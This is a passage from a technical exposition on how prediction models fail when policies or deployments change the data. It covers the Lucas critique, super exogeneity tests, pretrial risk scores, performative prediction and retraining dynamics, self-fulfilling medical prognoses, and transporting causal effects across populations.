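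Hendry and Santos's test looks for such shifts in two stages. First, the analyst models the policy variable $z$ from its past values and an indicator for each period, adding the indicators in batches because there are as many of them as observations. The software keeps the statistically significant indicators, which mark the times when $z$ moved unusually. The analyst then adds these indicators to the equation for $y$. If $z$ is super exogenous, the policy change affects $y$ only through $z$, so the indicators should not improve the prediction of $y$. If they do, the test rejects super exogeneity. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance when the policy changed.

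The test works well only for certain kinds of change. Hendry and Santos simulated 100 observations of two variables and altered the process after the 75th. When they changed every coefficient greatly but kept the long-run averages the same, a standard test for breaks, set to give a false alarm 1% of the time, detected the change in fewer than 13% of simulations. When they changed only the intercepts, by five standard deviations of the random errors, the same test detected the change almost every time, even if the shift lasted for a single period. They therefore designed their own test to detect shifts in averages.

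A relationship can also pass the test because the rule has never changed much. Vansteenberghe quotes Engle, Hendry and Richard as saying that invariance to all changes "must remain a conjecture until refuted". If the office ran the test after one increase in the audit rate, a good result would still be little evidence of what would happen if it abolished audits.

### The dispute over the evidence

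Economists have disagreed for decades about how much the Lucas critique matters in practice. Vansteenberghe's survey summarizes the main findings on monetary policy. In 2005, Glenn Rudebusch found that the critique had "a modest empirical importance" for models of monetary policy. He doubted that his test was too weak to detect large shifts. Jesper Lindé had taken the opposite view of such evidence in 2001, after finding that the super exogeneity test could not detect the critique's effects in samples of realistic size.

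Hendry and Santos's simulations help explain how capable researchers could disagree. A hundred quarterly observations cover 25 years, and a central bank may change its approach only once or twice in that time. If the change alters how the bank responds to inflation but not the average of any variable, a test is likely to miss it. Failing to detect a shift is therefore weak evidence against the critique in general, though it may be good evidence that a particular relationship is stable if the policy variable moved a long way and stayed there.

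In 2003, Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer compared forward-looking models, which explicitly include people's expectations of the future, with backward-looking models, which use only past data. They found that some forward-looking models were less stable than backward-looking models that also fitted the data better, although Lucas's argument implies that forward-looking models should hold up better when policy changes. If a model describes expectations wrongly, its supposedly deep parameters will absorb the error and may shift with the policy. Modellers therefore have to test whether a relationship is structural, even if they derived it from a theory of choice.

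Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro (2020) interpret the flattening of the Phillips curve as an example of the Lucas critique. A central bank that cools the economy whenever demand threatens to raise inflation will remove most of the correlation between demand and inflation from the data. The estimated curve flattens because the policy succeeds, even if firms set prices as before. An analyst who assumed the flat curve meant that demand had little effect on inflation would wrongly conclude that the bank could stop responding without much effect on inflation.

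### Learned models under a new rule

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, used simulated economies to test how machine learning models perform when the policy rule changes. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model is a set of equations for an economy in which households and firms plan ahead and the policy rule appears explicitly. Because Xu could solve the equations again for any rule, he could generate data from before and after a policy change and know the right answer in both cases.

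Xu trained five kinds of model, from a linear regression to transformers, to predict the next period's economy from the current one and the shocks. Some were trained only on data from the old rule, and others on the same amount of data covering several rules and larger shocks. Xu then tested them all after a rule change. The errors below are relative to the normal variation of each economy's variables, and each range covers the five kinds of model.

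| What the new rule changes | Error after training on the old rule | Error after training on several rules |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 0.69 to 2.91 | 0.02 to 0.30 |
| Unemployment benefit | 3.35 to 5.68 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Carbon tax | 4.56 to 6.91 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Cost of starting a firm | 12.90 to 18.88 | 0.03 to 0.72 |
| Central bank's response to inflation | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
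| Response of taxes and spending to debt | 0.25 to 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Central banks' response to the exchange rate | 0.16 to 0.27 | 0.07 to 0.24 |

In the government spending economy, the models' errors under the old rule were about 0.004 to 0.08, so an ordinary test on held-out data would not have revealed the problem. The large failures occurred where the new rule moved the economy far from its usual state. Lower entry costs, for example, raised the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4. The new rules in the last three rows kept the economy closer to its usual state, and models trained only on the old rule did tolerably well. For these rules, the wider training sometimes made predictions worse. In a model of the euro area and the United States with 230 variables, it cut the linear regression's error from 0.17 to 0.03 but raised the errors of the three most complex models, in one case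 from 0.19 to 0.42.

In the first four rows, training on several rules reduced the error by a factor of about 9 to 670. The wider training data included rules like the one in the test, so these figures do not show that a model can learn to predict the effects of a rule it has never seen. The benefits office would be in the same position if it already had records from years with 15% audits. Xu acknowledges this limitation and argues that a structural model has the advantage that it can generate such records when history has none. Xu has not yet compared this with other ways of widening the training data, so the economic theory may matter less than the variety of the data.

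The DSGE model also had an advantage that no model of a real economy has, because it produced the correct answers. Real economies differ from any such model, and a network trained on data from a wrong model would learn the wrong response. In a small example of this danger from Xu's results, a simplified, linear version of the government spending economy predicted the effects of very large shocks less accurately than an ordinary neural network did, with an error of about 0.80 compared with 0.37.

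### Pretrial risk scores after bail reform

Courts in the United States face the same problem with risk scores. Pretrial risk assessments are statistical tools that use past cases to predict which defendants can safely be released before trial. They often predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. Many places adopted these tools as part of bail reform, which aimed to keep fewer poor, low-risk people in jail. By the time Koepke and Robinson examined the tools in *Danger Ahead*, legislators in all fifty states had changed their pretrial systems, but the tools had learned from cases under the old ones. Koepke and Robinson call the results "zombie predictions" because the scores still reflect the old systems' risks after reforms have reduced them.

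There is good evidence that text message reminders, a common reform, reduce missed court dates. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, studied people in New York City who had received a summons for a low-level offence. A clearer summons form and text message reminders reduced missed court dates by 13% to 21% and led to 30,000 fewer arrest warrants over three years. The evaluation included 20,000 people in 2017 and 2018, according to J-PAL's *Text Message Reminders Decreased Failure to Appear in Court*.

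Suppose a tool trained on cases without reminders gives a defendant a 20% risk of missing court. If reminders reduce everyone's risk by 21%, the defendant's true risk is about 16%. A judge who imposes conditions on anyone above 18% would impose them unnecessarily on defendants with scores between 18% and about 23%, including this one. The tool would still rank defendants correctly, so it could be used to identify the riskiest. But reminders probably help forgetful people more than those who stay away on purpose. If reminders cut a forgetful defendant's risk from 20% to 12% but leave the risk of someone who stays away on purpose at 18%, the tool would wrongly rank the forgetful defendant as the riskier of the two.

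This case differs from Lucas's because a reminder changes neither the penalty for missing court nor the benefit of attending, so a model of fully informed, rational defendants would predict no effect. In Fishbane and colleagues' laboratory experiments, criminal justice professionals saw missed court dates as relatively unintentional, while laypeople saw them as more deliberate. The success of the reminders fits the professionals' view better. Lucas's conclusion can therefore hold even when his assumption of optimal choice is wrong, and a modeller who assumes that people respond only to incentives may predict the wrong response.

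Other parts of bail reform could raise risk. Defendants who no longer have to post cash bail lose no money if they miss court, which is the kind of incentive Lucas had in mind. Courts also release people they would previously have detained, and nobody can tell from the old records whether those people would have returned. An outdated score may then be too low. Koepke and Robinson's warning that the old data no longer apply is therefore better supported than any general claim that outdated scores are too high or too low.

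The New York studies measured missed court dates, not the accuracy of a risk score, and people with a summons for a minor offence may respond to reminders differently from people who might go to jail. A court could test its own tool by recording each defendant's score, sending reminders to a random half, and comparing the share in each group who miss court at each score. The comparison would show what the reminders change, and the results for defendants without reminders would show whether the old relationship between scores and missed court dates still holds under the court's other reforms. Refitting the tool on recent cases would also help, but the court would have to wait for enough of those cases to finish and repeat the work after the next reform.

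## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

A court's risk scores for missed hearings can become out of date when the court introduces text reminders. If the court sends reminders only to defendants with high scores, the scores also affect who misses court. Researchers use the term performativity for the influence of a deployed prediction on the outcomes or data it is meant to predict. Performativity can make a prediction come true. For example, a bank may charge a borrower more interest because a model predicts default, and the higher payments then lead to the default. It can also make a prediction fail, as when drivers avoid a road because an app has forecast a traffic jam. The usual remedy for an outdated model is to retrain it on recent data, but when predictions are performative, the retrained model changes the data again.

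### Whether a published forecast can come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people act on any forecast published with enough authority and so change the outcome. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, which he called a "self-fulfilling prophecy". In his example, a sound bank fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it will.

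In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern with a short mathematical argument. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) restates it using a response function $R$, where $R(p)$ is the outcome if the forecaster publishes $p$. A published forecast is correct if $R(p) = p$.

Suppose an app publishes the share of drivers it expects to take a bridge, and drivers respond according to

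$$R(p) = 0.8 - 0.6p.$$

If the app publishes 80%, only 32% of drivers take the bridge, and if it publishes 20%, 68% do. But if it publishes 50%, 50% do, so this forecast is correct even after everyone has reacted to it. Such a forecast exists whenever the outcome $R(p)$ is a continuous function of the forecast $p$ and both lie between 0 and 1. The difference $R(p) - p$ cannot be negative at $p = 0$ or positive at $p = 1$, so it must equal zero somewhere in between. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

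The argument shows that publishing a forecast need not make it wrong, but more than one forecast may be correct. In Merton's example, "nobody will withdraw their money" and "everybody will" can both come true, and the depositors would much prefer the first. The argument gives no method for finding a correct forecast if the forecaster does not know $R$.

Continuity can fail too. Suppose 80% of drivers take the bridge when the forecast share is 50% or lower, and 20% take it when the forecast is higher, so that no forecast is correct. Counts of drivers or voters never vary continuously, but this is a serious problem only when a threshold moves many people at once. If people change their minds one at a time, some forecast will be right to within about one person.

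Later economists disagreed about how often correct public forecasts exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still argued that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves.

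### Models that produce their own test data

A machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each person rather than one forecast for everybody. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that introduced the subject to machine learning, describe its influence with a distribution map. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying it. The distribution map is the function $\mathcal{D}$, which assigns a distribution to every possible model. (The strategic classification described earlier is a special case.)

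The first section's $R_Q(f)$ measured a model's expected loss on the distribution $Q$ that it meets in use. Here $Q$ depends on the model, and the expected loss becomes the performative risk,

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(Z;\theta)],$$

where $Z$ is an input together with its outcome. Perdomo and colleagues define two ways in which a model can be the best available:

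$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}[\ell(Z;\theta)], \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{PR}(\theta).$$

The performatively stable model $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$ has the lowest loss of any model on the data that $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$ produces, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. The performatively optimal model $\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}$ has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that it would produce.

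A version of Perdomo and colleagues' example, with invented numbers, shows the difference. A bank has equal numbers of borrowers in two groups, A and B. At the standard interest rate, 60% of group A and 40% of group B default. The bank's model predicts a default rate of $50\% + \theta$ for A and $50\% - \theta$ for B, and the bank sets each group's interest rate accordingly. A group's actual default rate rises by 0.3 percentage points for each point its predicted rate is above 50%, and falls by 0.3 points for each point below.

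A model trained on the old data predicts that 60% of group A will default. Once the bank uses it, 63% default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 63%, and 63.9% default. With further retraining, the predictions settle at about 64.3% for A and 35.7% for B, where they match the outcomes. This is the stable model, and its average squared error is 0.230.

The optimal model predicts default rates of 75% and 25%. The actual rates are then 67.5% and 32.5%, so every prediction is off by 7.5 points, yet the average squared error is only 0.225. Individual outcomes are hardest to predict when the default rate is 50%, and the exaggerated predictions push both groups' rates further from that point. The bank therefore improves its accuracy by making group A default more often. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning, which is fitting the data as they are.

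The bank could not find the optimal model from its current records. On data collected under the stable model, the exaggerated predictions have an error of 0.241, compared with 0.230 for the stable model. Their error falls to 0.225 only after the bank deploys them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce never contradict them.

### When retraining settles down

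Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model under three conditions.

- The distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive: if two models differ by some amount, the distributions they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times that amount. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least total effort needed to reshape one into the other.
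- The loss is $\beta$-smooth, so a small change in the data or the parameters changes its slope by at most $\beta$ times as much.
- The loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex in the parameters, meaning that it curves upwards around its minimum at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature $\gamma$.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model, and after $k$ rounds of retraining

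$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k \|\theta_0 - \theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\|.$$

To see why, suppose two banks deploy models that differ by 1 unit. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon$. That difference changes the slope of the loss by at most $\varepsilon\beta$, and because the loss curves by at least $\gamma$, its minimum moves by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this ratio is less than 1, the retrained models are closer together than the old ones. The same applies to the distance between any model and the stable one, so that distance shrinks every round. In the bank example the ratio is 0.3, and the first model's error of 4.3 points falls to 1.3 after one round and 0.4 after two.

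Retraining can fail if any of the conditions does not hold. With the threshold at the bridge, the app forecasts 80% and the outcome is 20%, so it next forecasts 20% and the outcome is 80%, and the forecasts alternate forever. Perdomo and colleagues constructed a loss that is smooth and convex but not strongly convex, for which retraining alternates between $1$ and $-1$ even if the model's influence is tiny. These constructed examples show that the theorem needs its conditions, but not that retraining fails whenever one is violated.

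When a model has little influence on the data, a stable model is also nearly optimal. If the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the data, then every stable model lies within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one. This helps a developer who wants accurate predictions and whose model has little effect, but many models are built to change what happens.

### Accuracy without a smooth response

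Schools often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed threshold, so two almost identical predictions can have very different effects. The theorem on retraining does not cover such cases. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can still always find accurate predictions efficiently, however people respond to them. The result requires that predictions affect outcomes but not the features they are based on, and that outcomes lie in a bounded range.

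Perdomo defines accuracy as multicalibration, which means average outcomes match average predictions within each of many groups and among cases with similar predictions. The forecaster achieves this with an algorithm that makes one prediction at a time and learns from each result. One such algorithm looks up its past errors in cases similar to the new one and chooses a prediction at which those errors cancel out. After $n$ rounds, the forecaster picks one of the $n$ past prediction rules at random for each new prediction. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

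The app can solve the bridge problem, in the sense of being calibrated, by randomizing its forecasts. Suppose it forecasts 50% on half of all days and 50.1% on the others. On half the days 80% of drivers take the bridge, and on the rest 20% do. The average outcome is 50%, and the average forecast is 50.05%. Someone who checks only whether forecasts of about 50% are right on average will find nothing wrong, although every forecast is off by about 30 points. Calibration is therefore always achievable, but the day-to-day accuracy most drivers would want is not.

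The algorithm's guarantee during learning holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. It would therefore still hold if drivers began to respond differently, provided the app kept updating after every outcome. The guarantee for the final, fixed rule holds only if people keep responding as they did during the $n$ rounds.

Perdomo also shows that calibrated predictions can be as uninformative as possible. Suppose an event's probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated but has an average squared error of 0.25, about the largest possible in this example. A forecaster who says 0% makes the event happen 1% of the time, so the error is only 0.01. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, Perdomo proves that multicalibrated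 predictions are performatively stable against the alternatives they were calibrated for. Calibration algorithms therefore produce stable predictions, but those predictions may be far from optimal.

### Feedback stronger than the signal

The retraining theorem also requires a model's influence to be weak, whereas a platform that ranks videos may influence what people watch more than the videos' quality does. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses what happens then. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently. Let $X$ describe a video and let $Y$ be its watch time, measured here relative to the average so that it can be negative. If the platform deploys the predictor $f_t$, the mean outcome is

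$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = a f^*(X) + b f_t(X).$$

The function $f^*$ is the stable signal, the part of watch time that does not depend on the model, such as a video's quality. The number $a$ is the strength of this signal, and $b$ is the strength of the feedback from the predictions.

The platform retrains by minimising the squared error plus a penalty $d$ on large predictions. For a given video with mean outcome $m = af^*(x) + bf_t(x)$, it chooses the prediction $v$ that minimises

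$$(v - m)^2 + d v^2.$$

Setting the derivative $2(v - m) + 2dv$ to zero gives $v = m/(1+d)$, so

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a f^* + b f_t}{1+d}.$$

The platform solves this problem for each video separately, so it makes no difference if the model also changes how often each video appears, as long as none disappears. The update leaves the predictor unchanged at

$$f = \frac{a}{1+d-b}\, f^*,$$

and each round multiplies the distance from this point by $b/(1+d)$. Retraining therefore converges from any starting point if and only if $|b| < 1 + d$. The table shows three cases with $a = 0.3$ and a first model that predicts 0 for every video. All entries are multiples of $f^*$.

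| Feedback and penalty | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 0.5$, $d = 0$ | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.5625 | 0.6 |
| $b = 1.5$, $d = 0$ | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.425 | 2.4375 | None; grows without bound |
| $b = 1.5$, $d = 2$ | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.1875 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the feedback is five times as strong as the stable signal, yet the model ends up ranking videos by $f^*$. If the first model had favoured some videos for no good reason, that bias would have halved every round. Developers usually add such a penalty to stop a model from fitting noise in a small sample, but here it keeps the effects of the model's own influence from building up over successive rounds.

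The model ranks the videos correctly in this case but underestimates their watch times. It predicts $0.2f^*$, while the actual mean is $0.3f^* + 1.5 \times 0.2f^* = 0.6f^*$, three times as much. This error matters to an advertiser who pays for predicted viewing time, though not to a platform that only needs to rank videos.

Without the penalty, the case $b = 1.5$ also has a stable predictor, $-0.6f^*$. Its predictions are exactly right, because $0.3f^* + 1.5 \times (-0.6f^*) = -0.6f^*$. But it ranks the best videos last, and they do badly because the platform hides them. Retraining would not reach this predictor from any other starting point, but the example shows that a stable and accurate predictor can still rank videos badly.

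When only the ranking matters, Hardt suggests that the platform rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of using the penalty. The ranking then converges for positive feedback of any strength, unless the first model is the exact opposite of $f^*$. Convergence can be slow. In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on its quality. With these weights ($a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$), even ordinary retraining converges, but each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 44 rounds to remove 99% of the initial error.

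The conclusion that better items eventually rank higher depends on feedback being equally strong for every item. Hardt also derives the limit when feedback strength varies. Without a penalty, it is $s(x)/(1 - b(x))$, where $s(x)$ is the stable part of the outcome and $b(x)$ is the strength of the feedback. A video with $s = 0.3$ and $b = 0.5$ ends at 0.6, and a better one with $s = 0.4$ and $b = 0.2$ ends at 0.5, so the worse video ranks higher. The stable signal may also reflect something other than quality. If viewers would avoid certain creators out of prejudice whatever the platform predicted, that prejudice is part of $f^*$.

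Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that developers train partly on text from earlier models. If each new training set contains a share $1 - \lambda$ of real text and a share $\lambda$ from the latest model, each round multiplies the model's distance from the real distribution by $\lambda$. With 10% real text, it again takes 44 rounds to remove 99% of the initial error. If developers instead keep all the old generated text and add new text in the same proportions, the error after $t$ rounds eventually shrinks only in proportion to $t^{-0.1}$, so halving the error requires multiplying the number of rounds by about a thousand. These results assume unlimited data and perfect training, so they leave out errors from finite samples.

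### Estimating the feedback from two rounds

A platform that knows $b$ can work out how much of its success comes from its own influence. In Hardt's model, two rounds of retraining are enough to find it. Subtracting the update formula for one round from that for the next gives

$$f_{t+2} - f_{t+1} = \frac{b}{1+d}\,(f_{t+1} - f_t).$$

In the last row of the table, the predictions go from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175. The second change, 0.025, is 0.5 times the first, 0.05, and multiplying this ratio by $1 + d = 3$ gives $b = 1.5$. The same numbers give a stable signal of $3 \times (0.15 - 0.5 \times 0.1) = 0.3$.

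This method assumes that nothing else changes between the rounds. Suppose viewers' tastes shift just before the second round, raising the stable signal's strength from 0.3 to 0.36. The third prediction is then $(0.36 + 1.5 \times 0.15)/3 = 0.195$ instead of 0.175. The ratio of the changes is now 0.9, so the platform estimates $b = 2.7$ and a stable signal of 0.18. A 20% rise in the signal thus makes the platform overestimate its own influence by 80% and underestimate the signal by half.

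If the strength of the signal and of the feedback can vary over time, the change in predictions from one model to the next reflects both the last update and this drift. A researcher with only one sequence of models cannot separate the two effects without further assumptions. The problem gets worse as retraining settles down, because the changes due to feedback become tiny while those due to drift do not. As with the hospital wards in the first section, a platform could separate feedback from drift by showing different predictions to randomly chosen groups of users at the same time.

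Drift harms retraining less than it harms the estimate of $b$. If the feedback always stays below $1 + d$ by some margin, the influence of the first model still fades. The predictions then follow the changing signal and may never settle.

### From a pilot to the whole population

These results mostly assume that the developer has unlimited data from everyone the model affects. In practice, an agency pilots a model on some people and then wants to know how well it will work on the rest, who will also react to it. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, derive upper limits on the error in this case. They assume that the pilot sample is drawn at random from the population, that the loss is strongly convex, and that similar models have similar effects.

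Suppose $m$ of the $n$ people in the pilot change in response to the predictions. When only the pilot group reacts, the limit on the extra error is roughly a sampling term that shrinks as $n$ grows, plus a reaction term that grows with $m/n$. A larger pilot therefore reduces the reaction term only if a smaller share of people react. The reaction term also grows with each round of retraining, exponentially if reactions are strong enough. When the population reacts too, the worst case is that the pilot group's behaviour confirms the predictions while everyone else's contradicts them. For example, drivers in San Francisco might follow a routing app's forecasts while those in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite.

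Rodemann and colleagues calculate the limits for German employment records, as an illustration only. A job centre might predict who will stay unemployed and send those people to training, which helps them find work and makes the predictions wrong. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one recorded feature change within 14 days. The records contain no actual predictions, but if those changes count as reactions, the model's error on the whole population exceeds its error on the sample by at most 0.3, with 95% confidence. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of this margin and reactions for 0.29. The margin is wide, because the error is measured as logistic loss, and predicting 50% for everyone scores 0.69.

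In a second, partly simulated exercise, Rodemann and colleagues varied the share of people sent to training from 1% to 50%, and the upper limit on the error rose with the share. They call this a fundamental trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. The evidence for that is weaker than the phrase suggests, because the error itself need not rise when its upper limit does. Changes can also help with learning. In Hardt's model, the platform can estimate $b$ only while its predictions are still changing. Consistent with this, Rodemann and colleagues advise an agency that wants the tightest guarantee to deploy the model it fitted before anyone reacted, and to use the later data to estimate how many people will react.

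### Medical predictions that confirm themselves

In medicine, a model can harm patients and look more accurate as a result. Fybish and Susnjak contrast their readmission model with a model that predicts death. Warnings from the readmission model lead to care that prevents readmissions. A high predicted risk of death, however, can lead doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient then dies as predicted. Nobody can tell from the record whether that patient would have survived with treatment.

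van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this happens. In their main example, a hospital wants to give fewer patients with terminal cancer radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital withholds treatment from exactly the patients who would benefit.

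Evaluators usually check a deployed model's discrimination, which is how well it separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't. The standard measure is the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table adds invented numbers to the radiotherapy example and compares it with a useful heart attack alarm, with 100 patients in each group.

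| | Radiotherapy withheld | Preventive drug given |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | Survival for six months | Heart attack |
| Rates before the model | 60% slow-growing, 40% fast-growing | 40% high-risk, 10% low-risk |
| Rates after the model | 60% slow-growing, 20% fast-growing | 15% high-risk, 10% low-risk |
| AUC before | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| AUC after | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Effect | 20 more deaths within six months | 25 fewer heart attacks |

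A hospital that judged both models by their AUC would keep the harmful one and withdraw the useful one, because the harmful model widens the gap between the two groups, making them easier to tell apart, while the useful one narrows it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran numerical experiments with treatments that help on average. Across a range of ordinary treatment effects, the AUC of harmful models stayed the same or rose, in some cases by more than 0.1.

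A change in AUC can still be informative if the hospital knows how it treated patients before. van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possible cases for two groups of patients whom the hospital previously treated alike:

| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | If AUC rises, the model was | If AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
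| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the last row and the heart attack alarm in the first. The table applies only if nothing else has changed. If the hospital also started admitting older patients, the AUC could rise or fall for that reason alone.

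Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment, meaning that its predictions match the outcomes in both periods, then using it has not changed those outcomes. If the same prediction is right in both periods, the outcome must be the same in both. So either each group of patients receives the same treatment as before, or changing a group's treatment made no difference to its outcomes. Such a model may still help patients plan, but it has not improved their treatment.

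In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would therefore have revealed a problem, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model, this evidence disappears. The new model predicts 20% survival, the hospital still withholds radiotherapy, and 20% survive. The model is now calibrated and performatively stable, and its AUC is still higher than before the hospital used it.

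The retrained model is even performatively optimal for squared error. Suppose the hospital treats anyone whose predicted survival exceeds 50%. The retrained model's average squared error is 0.20. To get the patients with fast-growing tumours treated, a model would have to predict more than 50% for them when only 40% would survive with treatment, and its average error would be at least 0.245. Their lower survival rate without treatment is easier to predict, so choosing the most accurate model means withholding the treatment. Performative risk reflects patients' welfare only if the loss does. Perdomo notes that researchers can choose a loss that rewards good outcomes instead of accurate predictions.

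van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing the effect on patients directly, by randomly giving some doctors or clinics access to the model and comparing average outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, survival would be 50% without the model and 40% with it. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but other changes in care can distort the result. They also suggest building models that predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment, since the choice depends on the difference. When they reviewed guidance from American and European drug regulators, they found that it called for monitoring after deployment but concentrated on predictive performance.

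Their study contains no patient data, so it shows that such harm is possible under realistic assumptions but does not estimate how often it occurs. Its proofs cover only cases with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Doctors do follow the practice they warn about, using prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients expected to do badly. This may spare those patients a futile treatment or deprive them of a useful one, depending on how well the treatment works for them, which cannot be determined from the score's accuracy.

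## When causal models remain valid in a changed environment

A randomised trial can show how a prediction model affects patients at the participating hospitals. A hospital with older patients or different treatment rules will want to know whether to expect the same result, usually without running its own trial. Causal models seem well suited to this question because the process that produces an outcome often stays the same when the correlations around it change. Theorists know fairly precisely when this reasoning is sound, but whether it helps with real social data is disputed. The dispute began with a large study in which models based on causes did worse than models that used every available variable.

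### What has to stay the same

Suppose the university in the first section predicts students' results from test scores and school quality, and wants to use the same equation in a new region. The equation remains valid only if the mechanism that turns scores and schooling into results is the same there, including the influence of everything the equation leaves out. If the new region has stricter examiners, the equation's predictions will be wrong.

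The university must also have measured the direct causes. Without a record of school quality, the slope on test scores was 2 in one region and 1 in another, although the mechanism was the same in both. Finally, the new students must fall within the range of the old data. A line fitted to scores between 50 and 80 provides little evidence about students who score 20. Similarly, the line through two audit rates predicted a negative share of cheats at a third rate.

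If researchers assign a treatment at random, they can estimate its average effect in the trial population without bias, even if they haven't measured every cause of the outcome, because the hidden causes have no systematic link to who receives the treatment. To apply the estimate to another population, they need to measure only the variables that change the size of the effect and differ between the two populations.

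### Transporting the result of an experiment

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, work out when this is possible. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of a treatment in each age group. They want to know the effect in New York, where people are older. Write $P$ for probabilities in Los Angeles, $P^*$ for those in New York, and $do(x)$ for setting the treatment to $x$ from outside. If age $z$ is the only relevant difference,

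$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

The trial supplies the first factor and ordinary population statistics for New York supply the second, so nobody needs to run an experiment there.

Suppose a trial at one company finds that an AI tool raises the share of customers' problems that staff solve by 20 percentage points for novices and 5 points for experts. With 80% novices, the average effect is

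$$0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 5 = 17 \text{ points}.$$

At a second company with 30% novices, the average benefit is $0.3 \times 20 + 0.7 \times 5 = 9.5$ points. A manager there who relied on the published figure of 17 points would expect almost twice the true benefit.

To check whether the formula applies, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a causal graph and add a node $S$, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. In the example, $S$ has an arrow to age. The crucial assumption is that $S$ has no arrow to the outcome, which means that people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities. The formula is valid if the outcome is independent of $S$ given $x$ and $z$, once the treatment is set from outside. An arrow from $S$ to the treatment alone does not invalidate the formula. Staff at the second company may have their own reasons for choosing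 the tool, but random assignment removed the influence of such reasons from the trial.

Now suppose the second company requires a supervisor to approve every answer that staff write with the tool. Novices' answers wait in a queue, and the novices' gain drops from 20 points to 8. The true average effect is $0.3 \times 8 + 0.7 \times 5 = 5.9$ points, but the formula still gives 9.5. The approval rule changes the effect within a group, so the graph needs an arrow from $S$ to the outcome, and reweighting by experience no longer works. The Lucas critique concerns the same kind of failure. If some teams in the original trial had worked under such a rule, the company could treat approval as part of $z$ and use those teams' results. Otherwise, it needs new data collected under the rule.

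### Choosing what to reweight by

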